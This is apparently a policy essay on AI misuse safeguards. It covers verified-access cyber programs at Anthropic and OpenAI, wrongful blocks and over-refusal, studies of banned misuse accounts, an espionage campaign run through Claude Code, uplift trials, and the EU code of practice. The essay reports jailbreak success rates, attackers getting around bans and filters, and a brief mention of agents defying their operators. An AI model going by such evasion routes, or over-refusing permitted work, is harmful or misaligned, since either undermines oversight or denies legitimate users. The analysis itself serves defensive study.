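Hugging Face could switch models because it had the staff and hardware to run a large one itself. A reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for companies without such hardware. Another reader replied that the hardware for GLM-5.2 "does not cost a fortune", but didn't say whether a smaller model would be enough.

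Attackers can also switch models, and they may find it easier because they have no employer or compliance department to stop them from using a Chinese one. FAR.AI's researchers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, in almost every attempt. How much a block affects legitimate users or attackers therefore depends on how readily they switch and how good the substitute is.

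Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guarded model is worth 100 units to anyone who uses it for a certain task. When it refuses, 90% of attackers switch to an open model but only 40% of defenders do, and the rest of both groups go without.

| Value of the open model for the task | Average loss per blocked attacker | Average loss per blocked defender |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 14.5 | 62 |
| 50 | 55 | 80 |
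| 10 | 91 | 96 |

The block hurts the average defender about four times as much as the average attacker when the open model is nearly as good, but it takes most of the value away from both when the open model is far behind. The second case is the best reply to the argument from displacement, because the strongest guarded model may do things no open model can, and blocking those tasks denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

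There is some evidence for such a lead in cybersecurity, where AISI put it at four to seven months. The behaviour of banned users also suggests that Claude offers something they want. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes a group that repeatedly tried to return to Claude after Anthropic banned its accounts. Convenience may explain some of that persistence, but the group would have had little reason to keep trying if it thought an open model was just as good.

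Filters should then be strictest on tasks where the guarded model is furthest ahead of the alternatives. Reading a log doesn't seem to be one of them, since GLM-5.2 did it well enough for Hugging Face. The block probably did little to hold back attackers, who could also have used GLM-5.2, but it would have been a serious problem for a company less well equipped than Hugging Face.

The incident quickly became part of a political dispute over open models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, cited it when announcing the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that wants defenders to have advanced models they can control. Help Net Security reports that the alliance's members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good,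 but that in some fields open access may well help attackers more than defenders. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

Hugging Face's experience supports Nvidia's point about having a model ready, but it is poor evidence about who gains more from open models overall, because the attacking agents ran only on OpenAI's closed models. Those models' safeguards were switched off for the test, so no jailbreak was needed.

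In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (November 22, 2026), simeon_c made a more radical proposal, that developers drop most cyber safeguards and keep outer filters for biological weapons. The post followed an incident in which AI agents had defied the author's co-founder. It argues that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse makes it behave badly whenever a conversation comes near a forbidden subject, and that dropping most cyber safeguards would also help defenders.

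If that were true, overestimating attackers would have another drawback, because strict safeguards would make agents less trustworthy as well as less helpful. But nobody has tested the claim. The post proposes giving models prompts ranging from nearly cyber-related to plainly unrelated, and measuring whether bad behaviour increases near the forbidden subject. It also proposes comparing refusals trained into the model with filters outside it. Meanwhile, there are simpler explanations for why so many incidents involve cybersecurity. Cyber tests give agents powerful tools and difficult goals, and developers watch them closely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with their guardrails off, so active filters can't explain that incident, although earlier training might have played some part.

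### What verified access offers

As a more modest remedy, the companies have chosen to loosen safeguards for people they have verified. A typed claim of authorization is weak evidence because anyone can make one. A passport, a business registration or a record of past work is harder to fake, and a developer can check it outside the conversation.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October. It also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

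| Program | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
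| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Individuals and organizations | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organizations | None given |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences | Professional biology research and development | A first group of US participants | None given |

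The lowest tier at each company covers the work Hugging Face needed to do. Individuals applying for Defense Access show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants also describe their security work, and organizations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys their software uses at least once a week.

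Red Team Access also requires the organization to run background checks on staff, control the devices they use and restrict outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must show that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and provide evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

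Every tier of Anthropic's program includes its most capable models, the Mythos models, though the safeguards vary by tier. At OpenAI, Daybreak Blue lowers refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but normally leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and its successors. Loosening those requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher can therefore get help with malware from Anthropic's best model, but usually has to use a weaker one at OpenAI.

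Neither program removes every block. Anthropic forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, in all tiers. It also warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work.

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, said that the Life Sciences program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government and would open to more scientists soon. The program gives access to Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to a set of US organizations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A small university laboratory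 without a service agreement would not qualify, though a large public-health agency might well.

### Small firms and people without papers

Checks that are easy for a large company can keep out a small one. A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses, can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without either can instead qualify with at least one year of business registration, two testers with offensive-security certifications, and proof of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone and a firm that opened six months ago would both fail to meet that standard. They can still apply for Defense Access, but it doesn't cover the main part of their job.

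By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems, so a firm that works for clients must also apply to Anthropic separately for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. A small hospital that hires an outside company after a break-in therefore benefits from verified access only if that company has already passed both reviews.

Eligibility can also depend on where people buy access and where they are located. According to a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, Enterprise teams could apply through Cursor but users on individual plans could not. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access, and whether the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.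 These factors are sensible if the feared attacker is a foreign intelligence service, but they count against honest defenders in some countries.

Automated checks also make mistakes. OpenAI admits that a technical problem in its verification process caused it to remove some individual users' access, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check but still being turned down, after Anthropic had approved them immediately. This is one user's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't share, but applicants who never learn the reason can't correct an error.

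These exclusions are wrongful blocks too, although they don't show up in a filter's error rate. If 1,000 defenders need looser safeguards and a program accepts 600 of them, its developer could report excellent results for the 600 while the other 400 still face the ordinary filter. To show the whole burden, a developer would have to publish how many people apply, how many it rejects and how many of those it later accepts.

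### Waiting times and private data

In the week Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic aimed to decide applications within two business days. An October version of the program's page gave a target of seven business days, before the company set separate targets for each tier. Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, so even the fastest of these targets would have been too slow for a team that applied after discovering the break-in. Verified access therefore requires preparation, as does Hugging Face's own advice. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's program afterwards.

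Approval also wouldn't have given Hugging Face the privacy it got from running its own model. Anthropic requires members of the program to let it keep their data to watch for misuse, except for organizations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. An earlier version of Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose contracts didn't allow Anthropic to keep data. OpenAI doesn't promise zero retention with Daybreak either. An attack log may contain working passwords and customers' details, such as names and addresses, and the company can cancel only the passwords.

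Developers have reason to insist on keeping data. The banned group in the Tom's Hardware report tried to regain access to Claude through services that keep no data, presumably because it expected less scrutiny there. If verified users had looser safeguards and left no records, a developer would struggle to discover that it had approved the wrong person.

As a compromise, Anthropic proposes storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls and having the customer carry out any human review by default. It planned to phase this in from autumn 2026. This would protect a company against curious outsiders, but it depends on the company investigating its own staff honestly. That is reasonable for a bank worried about one dishonest employee, but it gives much less protection against a front company in which everyone is involved.

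Individuals also give up some privacy when they verify their identity. Some independent researchers publish under pseudonyms, partly because criminals may take revenge on them. To get verified, they would have to trust a provider with their legal identity, and a leaked list of verified researchers would be useful to the people they investigate.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Verified accounts are worth stealing because they have looser safeguards. Suppose 10,000 verified users each send 100 harmless requests a month that the ordinary filter would block. Loosening the filter for them avoids about a million wrongful blocks a month. If thieves or dishonest employees control ten of the accounts and send 100 harmful requests a month from each, the program also lets through 1,000 harmful requests a month, one for every 1,000 wrongful blocks it avoids.

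| Illustrative program | Harmful requests let through per month | Wrongful blocks avoided for each |
|---|---|---|
| Ten accounts in the wrong hands | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Stronger logins reduce them to two | 200 | about 5,000 |
| Ten accounts, each shut down after ten harmful requests | 100 | about 10,000 |

If stopping a harmful request is worth 1,000 wrongful blocks, the first program only breaks even, while the other two are clearly worthwhile. However, each harmful request may do more damage than one from an ordinary account, because these programs unlock more dangerous work. The number of stolen accounts will probably also rise as the unlocked models improve and thieves try harder to get access, so a low theft rate in the first year doesn't reliably predict the rate in the third.

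This is a good argument for the strict login rules, even though they are tiresome. OpenAI requires individual members to protect their accounts with a physical security key, which a thief can't copy remotely. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply, a month later than the date given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived software keys for Defense Access by December 15.

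A security key does not stop its rightful owner from misusing access. Background checks may reveal a past offence, but they are weak evidence about what an employee will do next year. Limiting the number of users reduces the opportunities for insider misuse, but it can also put defenders at risk. If an organization with Red Team Access exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose their looser safeguards until it removes the extra users. A company that hurriedly added staff during an attack could therefore bring back the stricter safeguards for everyone who was already helping.

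OpenAI also shifts some of the risk to its customers. Its contract terms for trusted access remove the usual limits on a customer's liability. Customers are liable for third-party costs from any use of approved credentials that breaks the rules, which might include use by a thief. Unlimited liability gives a customer a strong reason to guard its accounts. A large company can insure itself or absorb the loss, but a two-person firm may reasonably decide not to apply.

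Developers can help some of those firms without giving them direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is much lower when users receive only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, and can't give the model instructions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security service uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. A small company can benefit from the service without employing certified testers.

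The limits that make such a tool safer also make it less adaptable. A tool built to suggest patches can't reconstruct an intrusion, so Hugging Face's staff would have needed one built to read attack logs, from a provider willing to accept 17,000 lines of an attacker's activity. Some risk also remains, because a suggested repair reveals the weakness it fixes, and the provider still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

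## What is known about people who try to misuse AI models

Filters, identity checks and login rules all depend on the developer's idea of who is trying to get past them. The number of people who try determines what share of requests is malicious, and therefore how many legitimate requests a filter blocks for each malicious one it catches. Their skill and persistence determine how hard to break a safeguard must be. The additional harm a successful attempt would cause determines which subjects need a wide safety margin. Most of the public evidence comes from developers' records of users they banned and from trials in which volunteers attempt difficult tasks with and without AI, neither of which shows how many people try to misuse models.

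### Accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. The analysis leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify what the user did, so 832 is not a count of attackers, and the accounts are not a random sample of those Anthropic caught.

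About two-thirds of these users (560) got help writing malicious software. Only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The risk score combines points for the user's intent and skill, the model's potential contribution, and actual or potential damage. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and tools. These grades had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so they account for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak guide to how much a model helps someone. The grading may partly explain the low correlation, because an expert who hands everything to the model in short instructions can look like a beginner.

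The share of users who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at finding the riskier users, relative to the others, in about six months, which seems like a lot.

The scores could also have risen without any change in the users. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on how far the model could enable the harm and on how the user reached it. Anthropic released better models during the year, so the same request could earn more points in February than it had the previous spring. To that extent, the rise reflects greater uplift rather than more adversarial pressure. A developer should then reconsider its safeguards whenever it releases a stronger model, even if the same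 people are attacking it.

### One espionage campaign

The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the highest possible score, 100. Anthropic suspected a state of sponsoring the campaign, in which the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. In between, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, explored networks and chose its next steps without waiting for instructions.

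The group used 30 of the attack techniques in the catalog that Guru and colleagues worked from. The median user in their analysis used 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30, so a count of techniques would not have distinguished the group. Its skill was in building software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

A single campaign shows that such attackers exist, though not how common they are. Cyber safeguards designed only for a novice typing questions into a chat window therefore assume too weak an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, adds that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works in a similar way. Anthropic partly attributes this to free software that does much of what the espionage group had to build. But it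 picked these cases because they were notable or new and warns that they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers can work like this.

### Biologists with no stated intent to harm

The same document describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

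| Research | What the biology classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests that prompted the investigation | Editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
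| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Blocked very little | Computational design work, and progress reports in one case |

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) fits the first case much better than the last three, in which Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, though the company eventually banned the accounts. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were experts studying new compounds or, in the smallpox case, ways to weaken a virus.

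Skilled users are hard to recognize from what they ask. Anthropic argues that someone who states a harmful purpose openly is probably not very sophisticated, because a careful person would present the work as ordinary research. Some may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so a filter for bad intent would not have flagged their questions.

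This evidence is relevant to the choice between stricter filters and checks on who is asking. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, and Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access. The cases support this view for experts, but they provide little evidence on whether a novice with a school-level question needs checking.

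Anthropic found these users partly by looking for people in countries it doesn't serve. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would not have found a scientist working under their real name in a country Anthropic serves, so the cases can't show that hostile states account for most of the dangerous research on Claude.

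These cases are better evidence of persistence. In the first case, the operator of the platform that served the researchers regained access within days of the bans, which suggests that suspending accounts does little to stop such people. The operator also began sending biology questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse them.

### Hundreds of questions about poisons

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had banned users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, puts the number at "hundreds" worldwide and says most of the questions were about poisons. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* counts them from that summer onward. Pearl also notes that the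 *Journal* didn't fully explain how the questions came to light.

Digital Trends reports that experts later examined some of the conversations and judged parts of the answers dangerously accurate. According to The Decoder, employees thought high school biology students could follow some of the instructions. This indicates how simple the instructions were, but doesn't show how skilled the users were.

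Their intentions are just as unclear. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that those familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell real attempts from tests of the chatbots. One ChatGPT user who asked about a poison did mention killing their parents. No law required OpenAI to report the users to the authorities, and it didn't, so the police had no chance to find out which were serious.

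If only one in ten of these users meant harm, a filter would wrongly block about ten times as many requests for each dangerous person it stopped as the raw count would imply. The right margin also depends on how much harm a successful attempt would do. A poisoner might kill a few people, while an engineered disease could kill millions, so a developer needs separate counts for poisons and engineered diseases to set a sensible margin for either.

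### What a trial of 157 people found about hacking

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found a significant gap in what is known about how the growing cyber risk is spread across attackers, particularly those below expert level. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study, which was written by researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to help fill the gap.

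Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete and let half of them use leading AI models from 2025. The differences between the groups were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical experience, which is weak evidence that beginners gain most from AI.

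The trial also gives a rare measurement of how refusals affect people who keep going. Half of the participants with AI had at least one question refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Refusals made them less efficient, which helps against impatient attackers.

RAND's conclusion about uplift was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available that April (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for a total of less than $20, with simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Human participants had been given up to eight hours. The follow-up was not another randomized trial, and nobody was defending the simulated systems, so it doesn't show that a novice can break into a well-run company. But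 a developer that had relaxed its cyber safeguards because of the earlier result would have made a serious mistake.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters can't explain the results.

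Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, we would expect nine or ten completions in the AI group instead of four. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

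To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined results from all five tasks. They estimated that novices with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 of 1,000 novices would succeed with only the internet, that implies 142 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 74 to 262. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

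Other results also suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. The benefit was probably modest. A fivefold or tenfold effect would be hard to reconcile with these results, at least for novices using those models on those tasks.

Even a modest benefit can matter if many people try or if one success could be catastrophic, so the trial doesn't prove safety. But the laboratory was already equipped, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would also face those obstacles, and the trial doesn't show whether AI helps with them.

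The participants' inexperience also limits how far the result applies to other people. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The working scientists in Anthropic's cases would have much less trouble with either, so a low estimate of uplift for novices is a poor reason to relax safeguards meant for experts.

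The trial doesn't answer the question for later models either. Its participants had four hours of training and mostly used models released before August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Better models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. RAND's follow-up shows how quickly a finding of little uplift can become outdated, although laboratory work still requires hands-on skill and may change more slowly than hacking. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public, so a developer deciding how broad to make a biology filter today has to extrapolate from this one.

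### What the records leave out

A record of banned users contains only the people the developer caught. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the developer catches 90% of the novices but only 10% of the experts. Its record will contain 900 novices and 10 experts. Experts are 9% of the attackers but only about 1% of the record, so a developer who relied on it would probably design safeguards against too weak an attacker. OpenAI has called its evidence from banned accounts linked to China a "limited snapshot" of how such people use AI.

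Records of attempted misuse can exaggerate the pressure, because they may include students, journalists and amateur testers who wanted to see what a chatbot would do. A developer could overestimate how many people mean harm and underestimate how capable the serious ones are. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and the resulting filter could block too many ordinary users and too few skilled attackers.

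Safeguards also reduce the number of recorded misuse attempts by discouraging people from trying. If 1,000 people would misuse an unprotected model and a filter deters 900 of them, the developer will see attempts from at most 100. If the developer then removed the filter because so few people seemed interested, the other 900 would try too.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The filters may have driven attackers to weaker models, as the biology classifier did in the bird flu case. Attackers may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing, or had little time to try, since it was open to the public for only about 65 of those days. The finding is a reason to keep the filters if they drove attackers away, but a reason to loosen them if attackers had little interest in Fable anyway. Anthropic could help distinguish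 these two cases by checking whether the people it banned for misusing other models had first tried Fable and been blocked.

There may be no record of the most serious kinds of attack until the first one happens. By the calculation FAR.AI applied to failed jailbreak attempts, three years without a biological attack involving an AI model would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 63%. A yearly chance of 1% would be alarmingly high for an attack that could kill a million people, yet it would still leave a 90% chance of ten years without one. The early years are also poor evidence about later ones, because the models were weaker.

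Developers can learn from failed attempts and from steps short of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious cyber activity elsewhere. Investigators could also estimate how many of the "hundreds of users" who asked ChatGPT about poisons were dangerous if they could learn how many later bought ingredients or threatened someone.

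## The EU code of practice and company frameworks: which attackers a safeguard must withstand

So little is known about the people who misuse AI models that a developer can defend almost any guess about their number and skill. Written rules can narrow the range of guesses. The European Commission has tried to do this in the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own frameworks.

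### Who has to follow the EU code

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice describes one way to meet these obligations. Its safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

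Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory promises to follow the code's measures and can cite them as evidence that it complies with the Act, although the code warns that this evidence isn't conclusive. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. It may also face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

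The Commission couldn't enforce these obligations for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. No public decision appears to settle how strong a filter has to be, so companies have only the code's wording to guide them.

### What the code says about robustness

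The European Commission's code of practice requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. Fine-tuning is further training, which can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Under the code, whether a safeguard is robust enough depends partly on how the company releases the model. This is sensible, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it in private as often as they like.

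Signatories must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and the testing must be more thorough the more they rely on those safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. They must consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken. Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

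The code requires evaluators to be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the people who might misuse it. But the company itself writes the risk scenarios that define those people, so a company whose scenarios contain only novices can test at a novice's level and claim to have complied. The code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk to consider, which is close to a definition of adversarial pressure, but it gives no estimates of them.

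### A budget for thieves but none for jailbreakers

The code is much more specific about people who try to steal a model. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders, outside groups that don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The code describes the outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

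This makes public the kind of detail that American nuclear regulators keep confidential in their design basis threat. A million euros is more than thirty times the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical safety case.

For jailbreakers, the code specifies no budget, number of people or minimum hours of testing. Its closest guidance is that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design them and analyze the results. Five testers who attacked a filter for eight hours a day on all 20 days would put in 800 hours. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the five testers would have about a 19% chance of finding one. The ten professionals in the code's description of thieves would put in about 4,800 hours over three months and have a 73% chance. The rate comes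 from volunteers attacking an older system, so neither percentage is a forecast. But a filter could easily pass a 20-day test and then fail against a group that the code treats as realistic when it discusses theft.

One reason to assume a stronger attacker for theft than for jailbreaking is that a company can repair a filter within days but can't recover a stolen model, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. That could justify assuming a smaller budget for jailbreakers, but it doesn't explain why the code specifies no budget for them.

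### Does the code count lost usefulness?

The European Commission's code of practice barely addresses the problem of safeguards that also restrict beneficial uses. One recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the commitments, says that progress in safety includes methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and that such precision takes more work. Another recital says that measures should be proportionate to the risk.

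None of the ten commitments requires a company to measure wrongful blocks or sets a maximum rate for them. Signatories must list the topics on which they intend the model to refuse, but that list doesn't show how often the model refuses other requests by mistake. Under the code, evaluators should also look for refusals during capability tests, but only because refusals can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

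The code's glossary gives some support to critics who accuse a company of over-blocking, because it defines "appropriate" measures as both suitable and necessary. Blocking the question "What is protein?" is almost certainly not necessary to prevent an epidemic. However, the code also tells readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and it endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor. Both provisions push an uncertain company towards a broader filter.

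The code requires companies to leave a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for people getting past the safeguards. A company could provide it by widening its filter, limiting who can use the model or responding faster to new jailbreaks. The code treats these three options alike, although widening the filter does the most harm to legitimate users.

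### Anthropic's policy

In 2025 Anthropic organized its safety policy around levels and protected its most capable models with a set of measures called ASL-3. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind less careful companies if it slowed down alone.

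The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum, including classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, red-teaming, rewards for reported jailbreaks and exemptions for trusted users. This minimum limits missed attacks but sets no limit on wrongly blocked requests, so the early prototype that refused 44% of traffic would probably meet it.

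The policy assumes stronger attackers as models become more capable. Its first two thresholds match the two levels of danger in Fable 5's system card: people with basic technical training making known weapons, and a well-resourced team developing new ones. The policy describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs.

At the second threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make models so robust that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. If the company did only the minimum under this plan, its filter would cover more biology without becoming harder to break. Legitimate biologists would lose access to more of the model, while the team that the threshold describes might still get through. Anthropic may well do more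 than the minimum, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* names states only at the highest threshold, for AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and only in the recommendations. The company explains that high robustness against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. This is more candid than the nuclear commissioners were, because Anthropic's reason is that the attacker is too hard to stop, not that the attacker is unlikely. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the June order by referring to foreign military intelligence, he therefore named an attacker that Anthropic's plan does not promise to keep out.

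The policy has no threshold for users who carry out cyberattacks, even though this version took effect a week after the dispute over Fable 5's cyber filter ended. Anthropic restricts such use through other policies.

Anthropic's policy asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a particular test result. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations or protections will be needed, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments, but for now its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outside review is required only if the company's oversight trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model at the highest threshold and the published version leaves out important information.

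The company must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The explanation compares releasing the model with not releasing it, and a model can be well worth releasing even if its filter blocks far too much.

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the EU code and a California law. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on May 28 and said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

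The two companies' documents cover different attackers.

| | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's summary, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Known chemical and biological weapons | Known chemical and biological weapons |
| Stronger groups | Well-funded teams developing new weapons | Experts developing new weapons, small organizations scaling up cyberattacks |
| State programs | Named in recommendations for the highest threshold | Not named |
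| Cyberattacks by users | No threshold | Three tiers |
| Required robustness | A strong argument, plus classifiers no weaker than those of 2025 | No test or level stated |

OpenAI's section on safety measures closely follows the EU code's sentence about robustness but omits the words about adversarial pressure. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that take account of how it releases a model. Elsewhere, the company says it assesses how well its safeguards work and may ask outside experts to stress-test them. Its section on theft covers insiders but doesn't describe an outside attacker.

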